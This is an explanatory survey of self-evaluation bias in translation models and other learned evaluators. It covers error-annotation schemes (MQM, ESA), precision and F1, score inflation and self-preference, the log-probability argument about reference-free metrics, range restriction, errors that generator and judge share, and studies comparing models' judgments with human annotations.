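# Self-evaluation bias in translation models and other learned evaluators

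## How translation errors are annotated and what it means to judge one's own work less accurately

In machine translation, self-evaluation bias is a systematic difference between how accurately a model judges its own translations and how accurately it judges comparable translations from other sources. The same large language model can now translate texts and annotate translations by marking their errors. Developers have good reason to use one model for both tasks because human annotators are slow and expensive, and a model that could find its own errors could also correct them or learn from them in training.

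Several lines of research suggest that models are worse at annotating errors in their own output than in other text. Most of that research studied overall scores or choices between two texts rather than the marking of individual errors. "Worse" can also mean several things, depending on how annotators mark errors and how researchers count the marks.

### Marking errors in a translation

The standard scheme in translation research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a general catalogue of translation errors that grew out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, and many later studies follow their version. An annotator reads a translated segment (a sentence or short passage) beside its source and highlights each stretch of wrong text, called a span. The annotator then gives each span a category,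 such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, usually because the meaning has changed. A minor error would be noticed but would not mislead. Each major error carries a penalty of 5 points and each minor error a penalty of 1.

Take the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano*, "We don't speak Italian", and suppose a system renders it as "We doesn't speak Spanish." The annotator highlights "Spanish" as a major mistranslation and "doesn't" as a minor grammar error, so the penalty is 5 + 1 = 6. A flawless translation scores 0. (Some researchers write the penalties as negative numbers, which would make this sentence −6.)

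The scheme has two exceptions. Minor punctuation errors get a penalty of only 0.1, though a missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", counts as a major error. A segment too garbled for annotators to identify separate errors gets a single penalty of 25, which is also the worst possible score because annotators mark at most five errors per segment.

MQM needs trained specialists, and its scoring formula has some odd consequences. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, note that a passage with two major errors loses 10 points, while the same passage written twice loses 20, even though the translation is no worse. The formula also counts each marked error, so it can penalize one mistake more than once. In one of their examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German using the verb for entering data. This made both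 the main verb and its auxiliary wrong, so the annotator had to mark the mistake twice.

Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the highlighting and the two severities but drops the categories. The annotator then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The burrata sentence got 70. ESA has spread quickly. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly competitions supply much of the field's data, organisers used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

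Models' error annotations are usually tested against human ones, but human annotations vary widely. Kocmi and colleagues compared four rounds of annotation on the same English–German translations. Two groups using ESA marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 error spans per segment. A group using MQM marked 0.53, and the annotators of an earlier MQM campaign marked 3.37. The same model would look thorough when tested against one of these sets and careless against another. To compare how accurately a model judges its own translations and a rival's, the same annotators therefore need to mark both sets under the same instructions.

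### Trained metrics and prompted judges

The two main kinds of learned evaluator are trained metrics and prompted judges. A trained metric, such as COMET or MetricX, is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on human ratings to predict the rating of a new translation. Most trained metrics return a single number, though some also mark error spans. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for the task. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example called AutoMQM. Its prompt contains the source, the translation, a few examples annotated by humans, and an instruction to list the major and minor errors. The MQM formula then converts the list into a score. When the researchers instead asked the same family of models for a score between 0 and 100, the models almost always gave one of a few values, such as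 50, 90 or 95, which makes it hard to tell decent translations apart.

Evaluators of either kind may work with or without a human reference translation. The reference-free case matters most for self-evaluation, because a system that has just translated a new document usually has no human translation of it.

A trained metric is normally a different model from the translator, but a prompted judge can be the same model, and it can do other jobs too. In *MQM-APE*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested a method of the same name on translations from the 2022 WMT competition. One model marks the errors in a translation, rewrites the translation to repair each of them, and then decides whether the rewrite is an improvement. The method drops errors whose repair brings no improvement. If that model had also produced the translation, a single model would have done every step.

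The distinction between the kinds of evaluator has also become less clear. Lavie and colleagues list the 2025 version of MetricX as a fine-tuned Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. If a developer uses it to score a Gemma-based translator, the trained metric and the translator both derive from Gemma models. This may cause some of the same problems as self-evaluation, though it isn't self-evaluation in the strict sense.

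### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of an annotator's marks that fall on real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the annotator marks. An annotator can buy either at the expense of the other: marking everything gives perfect recall, and marking only the one most blatant error gives high precision. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

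F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AutoMQM's models covered over half of the words that human annotators had marked as part of major errors, but the larger model's spans averaged about five words, compared with two in the human annotations, which lowered precision.

Conventions differ on when two marked errors match. Suppose a human highlights "Spanish" in the sentence above and a model highlights "speak Spanish". Counting by characters, the model marked 13, got 7 right and missed none, so precision is 0.54, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.70. If the model also called the error minor where the human called it major, the rule used at WMT in 2025 gives half credit for the shared characters, and F1 drops to 0.35. A looser convention accepts any two spans that share at least one character, which gives the same answer an F1 of 1. Even under this looser rule, *Large Language Models for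 Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an F1 of only 0.39 to 0.44 between four language models and human annotators, compared with 0.51 between two humans.

The method of averaging also affects how self-evaluation is measured. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) pools all spans in the test set before computing precision and recall. Averaging scores computed for each segment instead gives a segment with one error the same weight as a segment with five. This can overstate the performance of an evaluator with low recall, such as one that is lenient on its own work. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) describes a further defect of F1, which gives zero to every annotation that misses the true errors entirely, whether it marks one character or half the sentence. Many segments from a strong translator contain no errors, and in those segments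 F1 penalizes a single overcautious mark as heavily as a badly wrong annotation.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a model annotates 100 of its own translations and 100 from another system. Human experts have found 20 bad translations and 80 good ones in each set, so the two systems are equally good. The model either flags a translation as bad or lets it pass, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

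| Invented figures | Own translations | Rival's translations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad translations flagged (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Good translations flagged (of 80) | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 67% | 64% |
| Recall | 40% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 86% |
| Translations reported as bad | 12 | 22 |

The model's overall accuracy is nearly the same on its own translations as on the rival's. It correctly judges 8 bad and 76 good translations of its own, or 84%, and 14 bad and 72 good translations of the rival's, or 86%. Good translations dominate both totals, and a judge that never flagged anything would still reach 80%. Recall differs much more, since the model misses 12 of its own 20 bad translations and only 6 of the rival's 20. Anyone who relied on its reports would also conclude that the rival produces almost twice as many bad translations, when both produce the same number.

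Balanced accuracy is less misleading than plain accuracy. It averages the share of good items a judge accepts and the share of bad items it rejects, and comes to 67.5% on the model's own work and 80% on the rival's. Studies of answer-checking, such as *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), often call these two shares the true positive rate (correct answers accepted) and the true negative rate (wrong answers rejected). The true negative rate is what this example calls recall.

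The example is also simpler than real data because both sets contain the same number of bad translations, and F1 depends on that number. If the rival had produced only 10 bad translations in 100, and the model had still caught 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, F1 would have been 0.54 instead of 0.67. A lower F1 on one system's output can therefore simply mean that the system makes fewer errors.

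### Score inflation, loss of discrimination and self-preference

*Score inflation* means rating one's own output higher than its measured quality warrants. In the table, the model counts 12 bad translations in its own work, when there are actually 20. It counts 22 in the rival's work, which is close to the actual number.

*Loss of discrimination* means being less able to tell one's own good outputs from one's own bad ones. The fall in recall in the table does not establish such a loss. Suppose the model internally assigns each translation a probability of being bad, and that in both sets 8 bad and 4 good translations get a high probability, 6 bad and 4 good ones get a middling probability, and the rest get a low one. If the model flags the high and middling cases in the rival's set but only the high ones in its own, the result matches the counts in the table. Its ability to sort good from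 bad would be identical on both sets, and only its threshold for reporting an error would differ. Researchers cannot distinguish the two faults from yes-or-no flags alone. With graded scores, they can check how often a bad translation gets a worse score than a good one within each set.

A model that adds ten points to the score of everything it writes can still pick the best of its own five drafts, because all five get the same bonus, but its scores will mislead anyone comparing it with a competitor. Picking the best draft depends on discrimination, the ability to tell better translations from worse ones, so a model that has lost this ability picks badly even if its average score is right.

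*Self-preference* concerns choices between texts: a judge prefers its own output to somebody else's more often than quality justifies. The qualification matters, since a judge that is the better translator ought to prefer its own work most of the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the legitimate part from the rest. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the judge's own output really is better, *w* the average probability that the judge votes for its own output in those pairs, and *l* the average probability that it does so in the pairs where its own output is worse. Then

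bias = (1 − *a*) × *l* − *a* × (1 − *w*)

The term before the minus sign is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own losing output, and the term after it is the share in which the judge votes against its own winning output. The two can cancel out. With invented values of *a* = 0.6, *w* = 0.8 and *l* = 0.3, each term equals 0.12 and the bias is zero, although the judge picks the wrong text 24% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore look only at *l*, the rate at which a judge votes for its own output when that output has lost.

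Score inflation can lead to self-preference, as when the model in the table makes an equally good rival look worse. But a judge could also score texts fairly one at a time and still prefer its own when it sees two side by side. Pairwise choices and error annotation therefore need separate study, since results from either one are weak evidence about the other.

### Some translators' errors are harder to find

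Even when measured cleanly, a model's lower recall on its own output may have a cause unrelated to authorship. Good translators make few obvious mistakes, and their remaining errors tend to read smoothly and look plausible, so they may be hard for any judge to find. If a strong model annotates its own output and a weaker model's, it will probably catch a larger share of the weaker model's errors because they are easier to spot.

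The evidence for this effect is good, at least outside translation. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared wrong answers only on problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once. Nearly all the checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the model that wrote them was more capable. Qwen2.5-72B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Family preference could have contributed to this difference, since both Qwen models come from the same developer, but the pattern holds across developers. The researchers' explanation is that weaker models contradict themselves and make other surface slips, whereas a stronger model that makes an early mistake carries it consistently through to the end.

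In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) found that the automatic metrics of the time were least sensitive to differences in quality when the translations were good and resembled one another. Those metrics were mostly judging other systems' work, so authorship is very unlikely to have been the cause.

A fair test therefore needs a second judge on the same outputs. Suppose, in the invented example, that an unrelated model annotates the same 200 translations and catches 9 of the 20 bad ones in the first model's set and 13 of the 20 in the rival's. Its recall is 45% and 65%, a gap of 20 points, even though it wrote neither set. The first model's gap was 30 points, so difficulty accounts for roughly 20 of those and authorship may explain the other 10. If the second judge had also shown a gap of 30 points, there would be no evidence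 of self-evaluation bias, although the first model's own figures would be unchanged.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as checkers of their own and each other's solutions to hard mathematics problems. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so at least part of the effect comes from the errors themselves rather than from self-evaluation bias. Claude was the weakest of the three, and all three models, including Claude itself, were best at catching errors in Claude's solutions.

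The second judge should be neither too weak nor too closely related to the translator. Claude was unable to identify errors in the two stronger models' solutions, and a judge that weak will show a large gap in favour of any strong translator's output, whichever model wrote it. A judge closely related to the translator may overlook the same errors for the same reasons, which can make a real bias look as if the errors were just hard to detect.

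Roytburg and colleagues keep the judge the same and change the text. Wherever a judge's own answer has lost to a reference answer, they find another model's answer that lost to the same reference on the same question, and ask the judge to compare that one with the reference instead. They then measure self-preference as how much more likely the judge is to vote for its own losing answer than for the other model's. Across 37,448 comparisons on tasks from coding to summarising, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured.

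On German–English translation the reduction averaged about 83%. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, voted for its own inferior translations 42.4% of the time, only 3.1 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior translations. The difference was also 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and it was 8.1 points for Gemma-2-9B. All three differences remain statistically distinguishable from zero.

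These are small open models from 2024. Three other language models, rather than human annotators, decided by majority vote which translation in each pair was better. Matching translations that lost to the same reference is also imprecise, because one may have lost through a glaring omission and the other through a slightly wrong verb. Still, a self-preference figure published without such a control probably overstates the effect of authorship, perhaps by a large factor. The control is less informative about error annotation, where a model has no second text to compare with and can go wrong by leaving a span unmarked.

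## Theoretical reasons to expect a generator to misjudge its own output

Differences in difficulty may explain much of the measured bias, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect a model to misjudge its own work. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes one such argument about automatic metrics. The strictest version of the argument covers only judges that score a text by its probability. Prompted judges may still do worse on their own output, either because the scores are too close together or because the judge repeats the mistake that caused the error.

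### A reference-free metric can also translate

A translation system combines a scoring function with a search procedure. The scoring function takes a source text *x* and a candidate translation *y* and returns a number, and the search procedure looks for the candidate with the highest number. A reference-free metric also takes *x* and *y* and returns a number. Anyone who adds a search procedure to such a metric, *M*, therefore has a translation system:

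g(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *M*(*x*, *y*)

No other system can beat this one on *M*, however good its translations are. Reference-based metrics differ because they also require a human translation, which a system does not have while translating.

This is true even of a perfect metric, whose highest-scoring translation would be the best one. But real metrics make mistakes, and a search for the highest score tends to find texts that the metric overrates. Even a translation better than g(*x*) cannot score higher. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers who try to maximise such a metric will make their systems more like the model inside the metric, and not necessarily more like a human translator.

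The consequence for self-evaluation is clearest when generator and judge use the same score. A neural translation model assigns a probability to each word, given the source and the words before it, and the log-probability of a translation is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a model outputs its most probable translation, ŷ, and then judges translations by the same log-probability. For every other translation *y* of that source,

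log p(ŷ | *x*) ≥ log p(*y* | *x*)

A model that outputs its most probable translation and scores translations by log-probability can never rate a human translation above its own, even if the human one is much better. The German sentence *Er hat einen Kater* can mean "He has a tomcat" or "He has a hangover." If a model gives these translations hypothetical probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, it outputs "He has a tomcat." As a judge, it then scores the tomcat translation at −0.69 and the hangover translation at −1.20, even if the man has a hangover.

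The inequality only compares translations of the same source. A model may give its best translation of an easy sentence a much higher probability than its best translation of a hard one, so log-probability can still help identify risky translations. Practical systems also approximate the search, or pick words partly at random, so another translation sometimes scores higher than the model's own.

### What happened when researchers optimised the metrics

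Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on Prism-src, a metric that scores a translation by its average log-probability per word under a multilingual translation model. They used that model to translate the test sentences from the 2019 WMT competition with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial translations at each step. These translations got the highest Prism-src scores in every language pair, but only average scores from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares translations with human references.

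The human references scored below many of the competing systems. In German–English, only one system scored lower than the reference. For one sentence, about a man who is not ill but has "quite a hangover", the reference scored −1.6, while the optimised translation, which rendered the hangover as "one powerful cat", scored −0.4.

COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET, cannot generate text efficiently, so the researchers took candidate translations from Facebook's 2019 system and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. The selected German–English translations scored 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the competition. Reference-based metrics again often rated the results as average or worse. COMET-QE was less likely to mark down human translations, which the researchers attribute to the human ratings in its training data.

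They also compared each competing system's output with the translation that the metric itself scored highest, as if it were the human reference. The similarity scores correlated with Prism-src's scores at 0.95 on average and with COMET-QE's at 0.92. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they appear to be, because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another, so even an unbiased metric would give high scores to systems whose output resembles its top-scoring translation. Human annotators also did not rate the optimised translations, and the metrics used instead reward similarity to one particular reference.

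More encouragingly, an earlier study of Prism-src showed that a model can rank systems that translate better than it does. In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) trained a larger version of the model, whose own translations ranked around the middle of the 2019 field. Its log-probabilities correctly ordered 88% of the 885 system pairs in which human raters had found a clear difference. BLEU, a traditional metric that counts words and phrases shared with a human reference, correctly ordered 87%.

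Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether their model overrated the systems whose output most resembled its own, and found that it both overrated and underrated them. But their model was unusual, and even the closest systems may have been too different for a bias to appear. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, but accept that the earlier study found no harm to the rankings. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) leaves the question open.

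Both teams expect such a metric to favour its own model's output, and they disagree only over how far this extends to similar systems. Rankings of whole systems average over many sentences, so mistakes on single sentences can cancel out. Thompson and Post (2020), who introduced Prism in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, found that a human reference improved Prism's judgments of single segments in all but one language pair. They suggest that the reference helped mainly with systems stronger than Prism's own model.

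### The same bias in summaries

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 summary evaluators for self-bias. Most were built on early language models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. Each evaluator scored a summary by its log-probability, given either the source document or a human-written summary. Models from the same families wrote the summaries, using 500 documents from each of two news collections.

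Evaluators tended to give higher scores to summaries from their own underlying model. The effect was stronger when the writer and evaluator matched in size and fine-tuning, and when there was no human summary for comparison. The argument about log-probability predicts this last result, because an evaluator given only the source document computes the same probabilities as the model that wrote the summary, while adding a human summary changes the input.

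Training data also affected the scores. T5 evaluators trained on a dataset of one-sentence summaries scored BART models trained on the same dataset above T5 models that were not. The scores apparently depended on whether the evaluator had been trained on that style of summary, as well as on whether the model it scored was also T5.

Part of BART's apparent self-bias may be a preference for length, since most BART and GPT evaluators gave higher scores to longer summaries and some of the BART models wrote the longest ones. The comparison with human ratings is also inconclusive. No evaluator's scores correlated strongly with the ratings, but the samples were small, and experts had given the BART and T5 summaries averages above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for the ratings to vary.

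### Prompted judges do a different computation

Prompted judges read a finished translation and score it, whereas these metrics reuse the generator's probabilities as scores. A model that gave "tomcat" a probability of 0.5 while translating may well mark the word as a major mistranslation when asked to look for errors. The translation that the judge scores highest therefore need not be the one that the model would write.

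*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) reports a case with no sign of inflation. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked translated film and television dialogue against a list of requirements for each line. It scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok 4.3 did, well within chance, and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. However, Gemini had also written the requirements, so all three judges were applying its standard for a successful translation, which could hide a bias.

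Prompted judges seem to give higher scores to models that are similar to them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between judges' scores for other models and those models' similarity to the judge. A relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The inequality for log-probabilities cannot explain a result like this.

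### Selection narrows the range of scores

If a university admits only applicants with high test scores, the test will seem to predict little about success among the students it admits. Their scores are all similar, so other influences on success dominate. Statisticians call this range restriction. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores correlated with later success at 0.57. Among the 20% with the best combination of test score and school grades, the correlation was only 0.37, although the test was the same. (Part of the drop came from combining the two criteria.)

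Generation is also a kind of selection. A model that outputs only texts it scores highly has already discarded the low-scoring ones, so the scores of the texts that remain lie close together. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a standard formula for recovering the original correlation, and rearranging it shows how much selection takes away. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality among all candidates, and let *u* be the standard deviation of the scores after selection divided by the standard deviation before it. Among the selected texts, the correlation is

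r = *u*ρ / √(1 − ρ² + *u*²ρ²)

If ρ is 0.6, r is about 0.35 when selection halves the spread of scores and about 0.18 when selection cuts the spread to a quarter. The formula assumes that quality rises in a straight line with the score and that the scatter around the line is the same at every score.

Selection lowers a judge's correlation with quality less if the judge played no part in it. Suppose that two judges' scores each correlate with quality at 0.6 and with each other at 0.5. When the first judge's selection halves the spread of its own scores, its correlation with quality falls to 0.35, while the second judge's falls only to about 0.49. The first judge then looks worse on its own output, even though neither judge has changed. It does rank that output less well, but the drop is not evidence of leniency.

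Translation metrics show a similar statistical effect. Agrawal and colleagues (2024) compared several English–German translations of each source. When they kept only sources for which no translation had a major error, COMET's correlation with human scores fell from 0.46 to 0.20. The correlation for GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, fell from 0.46 to 0.37. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of human scores and the many ties may be responsible. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn gave a similar explanation for low correlations among the best systems in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020).

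Haznitrama and Oh found an even larger drop. When they mixed the output of ten systems, four metrics had correlations of 0.30 to 0.53 with their checklist scores. Within each of the two strongest systems, the correlations were close to zero. The checklist scores come from Gemini, not people, so some of the disagreement may be between two unreliable automatic methods.

The judges in these studies mostly scored other systems' work, so the results do not show how much a model's own selection contributes. A narrow range also does not always lower the correlation. In the English–Hindi data of *IndicQE-APE* (2026), two of three metrics correlated better with human scores on the batch with the narrower range.

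### Errors that generator and judge share

A model may also miss an error because it uses the same false information to judge the translation as it did to produce it. For example, the German phrase *mit Mann und Maus* means "with all means available", but a model that has learned only the literal meaning will translate it as "with man and mouse" and have no basis for marking that translation as wrong.

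Let *s* be the share of errors that rest on a belief the judge also holds, and *m* the judge's miss rate for all other errors. If the judge never catches an error of the shared kind, then

P(miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

The figures in this table are illustrative. The judge misses 20% of ordinary errors, whichever system made them. Half of its own errors come from false information that it still relies on when judging, compared with a tenth of another system's errors.

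| Illustrative figures | Own errors | Another system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share resting on a shared belief (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Miss rate for other errors (*m*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed after one check | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Missed after three independent checks | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The judge misses more than twice as many of its own errors as of another system's, although it is equally good at finding ordinary errors in both sets. Repeating the check helps much less with its own work. After *k* independent checks, the miss rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ, where *s* is the share of errors the judge always misses and *m* is its chance of missing any other error in a single check, so the rate never falls below *s*.

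*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses this problem for software that accepts an answer only if several checks approve it. In Han's model, the checker misses some errors every time and others only sometimes. Each round of checking removes the easier errors, so later rounds face the ones the checker is most likely to miss again. In one example, half the answers are initially correct and each check catches 70% of errors on average. Of the answers that pass five checks, 99.8% would be correct if the checks were independent, compared with 95.3% if the correlation between them were 0.3.

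A different model will usually share fewer of the generator's false beliefs, but it may also be a weaker judge. With *s* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.55, an unrelated judge also misses about 60% of the errors, so nothing has been gained. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the same trade-off for two models that judge a fixed set of claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. The share of false claims that both accept is

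*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A lower correlation reduces only the second term, and in their measurements pairing models from different families barely changed the total.

The size of *s* depends on why a model makes errors. Checking a translation can be easier than producing one, because a generator normally fixes each word before it writes the next, while a judge sees the whole sentence. A model may have learned both meanings of *Kater*, choose the wrong one, and then detect the error because a powerful cat makes no sense in a sentence about illness. That error is a slip and does not count towards *s*, which covers only mistakes the model would repeat if asked directly.

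Researchers call the advantage of checking over producing the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) counts checking as useful only if it is more accurate than approving every answer. If 90% of answers are correct, approving them all is right 90% of the time, so a useful checker must be more than 90% accurate. By this standard, a model that translates better must also judge its own translations more accurately to add anything as a checker.

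### How to tell the mechanisms apart

A single miss rate is not enough to identify the cause. The 60% in the table could also arise without shared beliefs if *m* was 0.6 because the errors were hard to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found with stronger models.

If log-probability is the cause, correct translations should lose points wherever their wording is unexpected, and human translations should lose the most. This penalty should shrink when the same model is prompted to judge the translation. A shared false belief would also lower the score of a correct human translation, but only where the translation contradicts that belief.

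Range restriction alone lowers correlations without inflating the average score. It also doesn't change the judge's chance of catching a given error, so recall on comparable errors should be the same in the model's own translations as in anyone else's. Adding the model's discarded drafts to the test set should restore the correlation.

Repeated checks should not catch errors that the generator and judge share, and the judge should miss these errors just as often when researchers copy them into another system's translation. A dictionary entry or a human reference should help far more than checking again. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found, consistent with this, that models answering questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for general leniency and for how hard the errors were to spot.

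But a judge can also accept errors it did not make. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers gave a model wrong answers it had not produced. The model accepted 31% of those that were hardest to reject, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question. How plausible an answer seems to the judge therefore affects whether the judge accepts it, even when the judge did not write it.

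All these mechanisms depend on the content of the text or on how its author selected it, so they would not explain why a judge changed its verdict when only the stated author changed.

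## Comparisons of models' judgments of their own and others' translations

To find out whether a model misjudges its own translations, researchers need a more reliable judgment to compare with the model's. A few have used human annotators. Others have used judgments from other models, which cost less and have produced the most detailed measurements, but may themselves be wrong. Models also make many mistakes when they annotate any translation, which makes a bias towards their own harder to detect.

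### How well models annotate any translation

Almaghout and colleagues tested four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) on three collections of translations. Each collection had at least two independent rounds of human annotation, so the researchers could compare the models' agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another. The table gives both as F1 scores, calculated either by treating any overlap as a match or by counting matching characters.

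| Collection | Two humans, any overlap | Model and human, any overlap | Two humans, characters | Model and human, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, MQM, 2 language pairs | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Web pages, MQM, 70 language pairs | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.25 |
| WMT 2025, ESA, 14 language pairs | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |

The models were especially poor at detecting minor errors. On the 2023 data, their F1 for minor errors was 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 between humans. For major errors, the best models reached 0.43, close to the human figure of 0.45. As translators improve, minor errors account for more of the difference between them, so a strong model checking its own work has to find the kind of error that models are worst at detecting.

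Some of the difficulty was mechanical. The models had to give the position of each error as well as its text, and at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted text, so the researchers had to locate the spans again by searching for the quoted words.

Models are better at comparing whole translation systems than at scoring single segments. For the 2025 WMT competition, Lavie and colleagues prompted 12 general-purpose models to score translations. GPT-4.1 was among the best of all the entrants at ranking systems, but on single segments it did worse than chrF, a simple metric that counts the short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Combinations of several models have come closer to expert annotators' judgments.

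A model can judge translations inaccurately without being lenient. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, compared three models with human annotators on Chinese–English translations, and all three marked more errors than the humans did. GPT-4o marked 3.3 errors per segment, compared with 1.6 for the humans. Many of the extra marks seemed justified. For example, GPT-4o objected to the translation "The battery is working" because the Chinese sentence meant that the battery was in use. The human annotators had apparently accepted the translation.

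The prompt also affected how strict the models were. Wang and colleagues later gave GPT-4o some examples, asked it to rate each error's severity from 1 to 5, and ignored errors rated 1 or 2. Its error count fell to about 1.4 per segment, but its span F1 rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. The number of errors a model finds in its own translations is therefore hard to interpret unless the same model has also annotated other systems' translations with the same prompt.

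### Comparisons with human judgments

In their 2024 study of high-quality translations, Agrawal and colleagues came closest to testing how a model annotates errors in its own output. One of their evaluators was the GPT-4-based GEMBA-MQM, and GPT-4 was also one of the translators. The researchers looked at the translations in which GEMBA-MQM found no errors and checked whether human annotators had found any. Across all systems, the humans agreed that the translation was free of errors in 71% of these cases for Hebrew–English, 52% for English–German and 37% for Chinese–English. (The last figure is poor but better than chance, since only 19% of all the Chinese–English translations were free of errors.)

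In a comparison of translation systems, GEMBA-MQM often found no errors in GPT-4's translations when human annotators had marked some. Missed errors inflate a translation's score, and this form of score inflation matters most for error annotation.

The result has two weaknesses. For each system, Agrawal and colleagues plotted the difference between the number of error-free translations and the number of faulty ones that an evaluator had passed. That difference depends on how many faulty translations the system produced, so a miss rate would have been easier to interpret. The study also lacked a good second evaluator. MaTESe, a trained metric that marks error spans, overrated many systems about equally, but it was so permissive that only 29% of the Chinese–English translations it passed were free of errors. It could hardly have shown whether GPT-4's errors were harder to find than other systems'.

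In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had six systems, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, translate English and Russian sentences into Chinese. Three human annotators and seven language models then compared about 1,600 pairs of translations for each source language, deciding which translation was more faithful, which was more fluent and which better kept the style of the original. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B both favoured translations from their own series more than the annotators did, on all three criteria and for both source languages.

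The judges were slightly later versions of the translators. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o judged translations by the August version, and Qwen2.5 judged translations by Qwen2. The study therefore measures a judge's preference for its own model family. It shows that this preference can persist after a model is updated, but not whether a judge would favour its own exact version more strongly.

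Gao and colleagues also plotted how often the other models chose the same translations. This is a useful control because all the models, not only GPT-4o, might favour GPT-4o's Chinese more than people do.

The judges made many mistakes. On faithfulness, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 63% of the pairs where all three annotators agreed and 49% of those where only two did. On average, the models changed about a third of their English–Chinese judgments when the two translations were swapped. Random mistakes push a judge's choices towards an even split, so they are more likely to hide a preference for a strong translator than to create one.

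Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models come to prefer their own output because they are exposed to so much of it during post-training, the later stages of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour.

Not every model shows the effect. In *DiscoX*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models judge long Chinese–English translations of specialist texts and compared their rankings with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, while the experts ranked them third. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no self-preference relative to the human rankings, and in the main results it scored GPT-5's translations higher than its own, at 76.7 points to 71.3.

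The design may have helped, because the judge looked for errors using a list of checkpoints that experts had written for each text, such as the correct translation of a particular term. A judge that is given the correct translation has less need to rely on the same judgment that produced its own mistranslation.

No study seems to have directly compared how accurately one model marks error spans in its own translations and in other systems', using the same human annotations for both, though one may exist among the many papers that accompany the yearly WMT competitions. Without such a comparison, the evidence that models annotate their own translations less accurately remains indirect. The studies with human judgments test whether a model passes its own faulty translations or prefers translations from its own model series, but not whether it can still tell its own good translations from its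 own bad ones.

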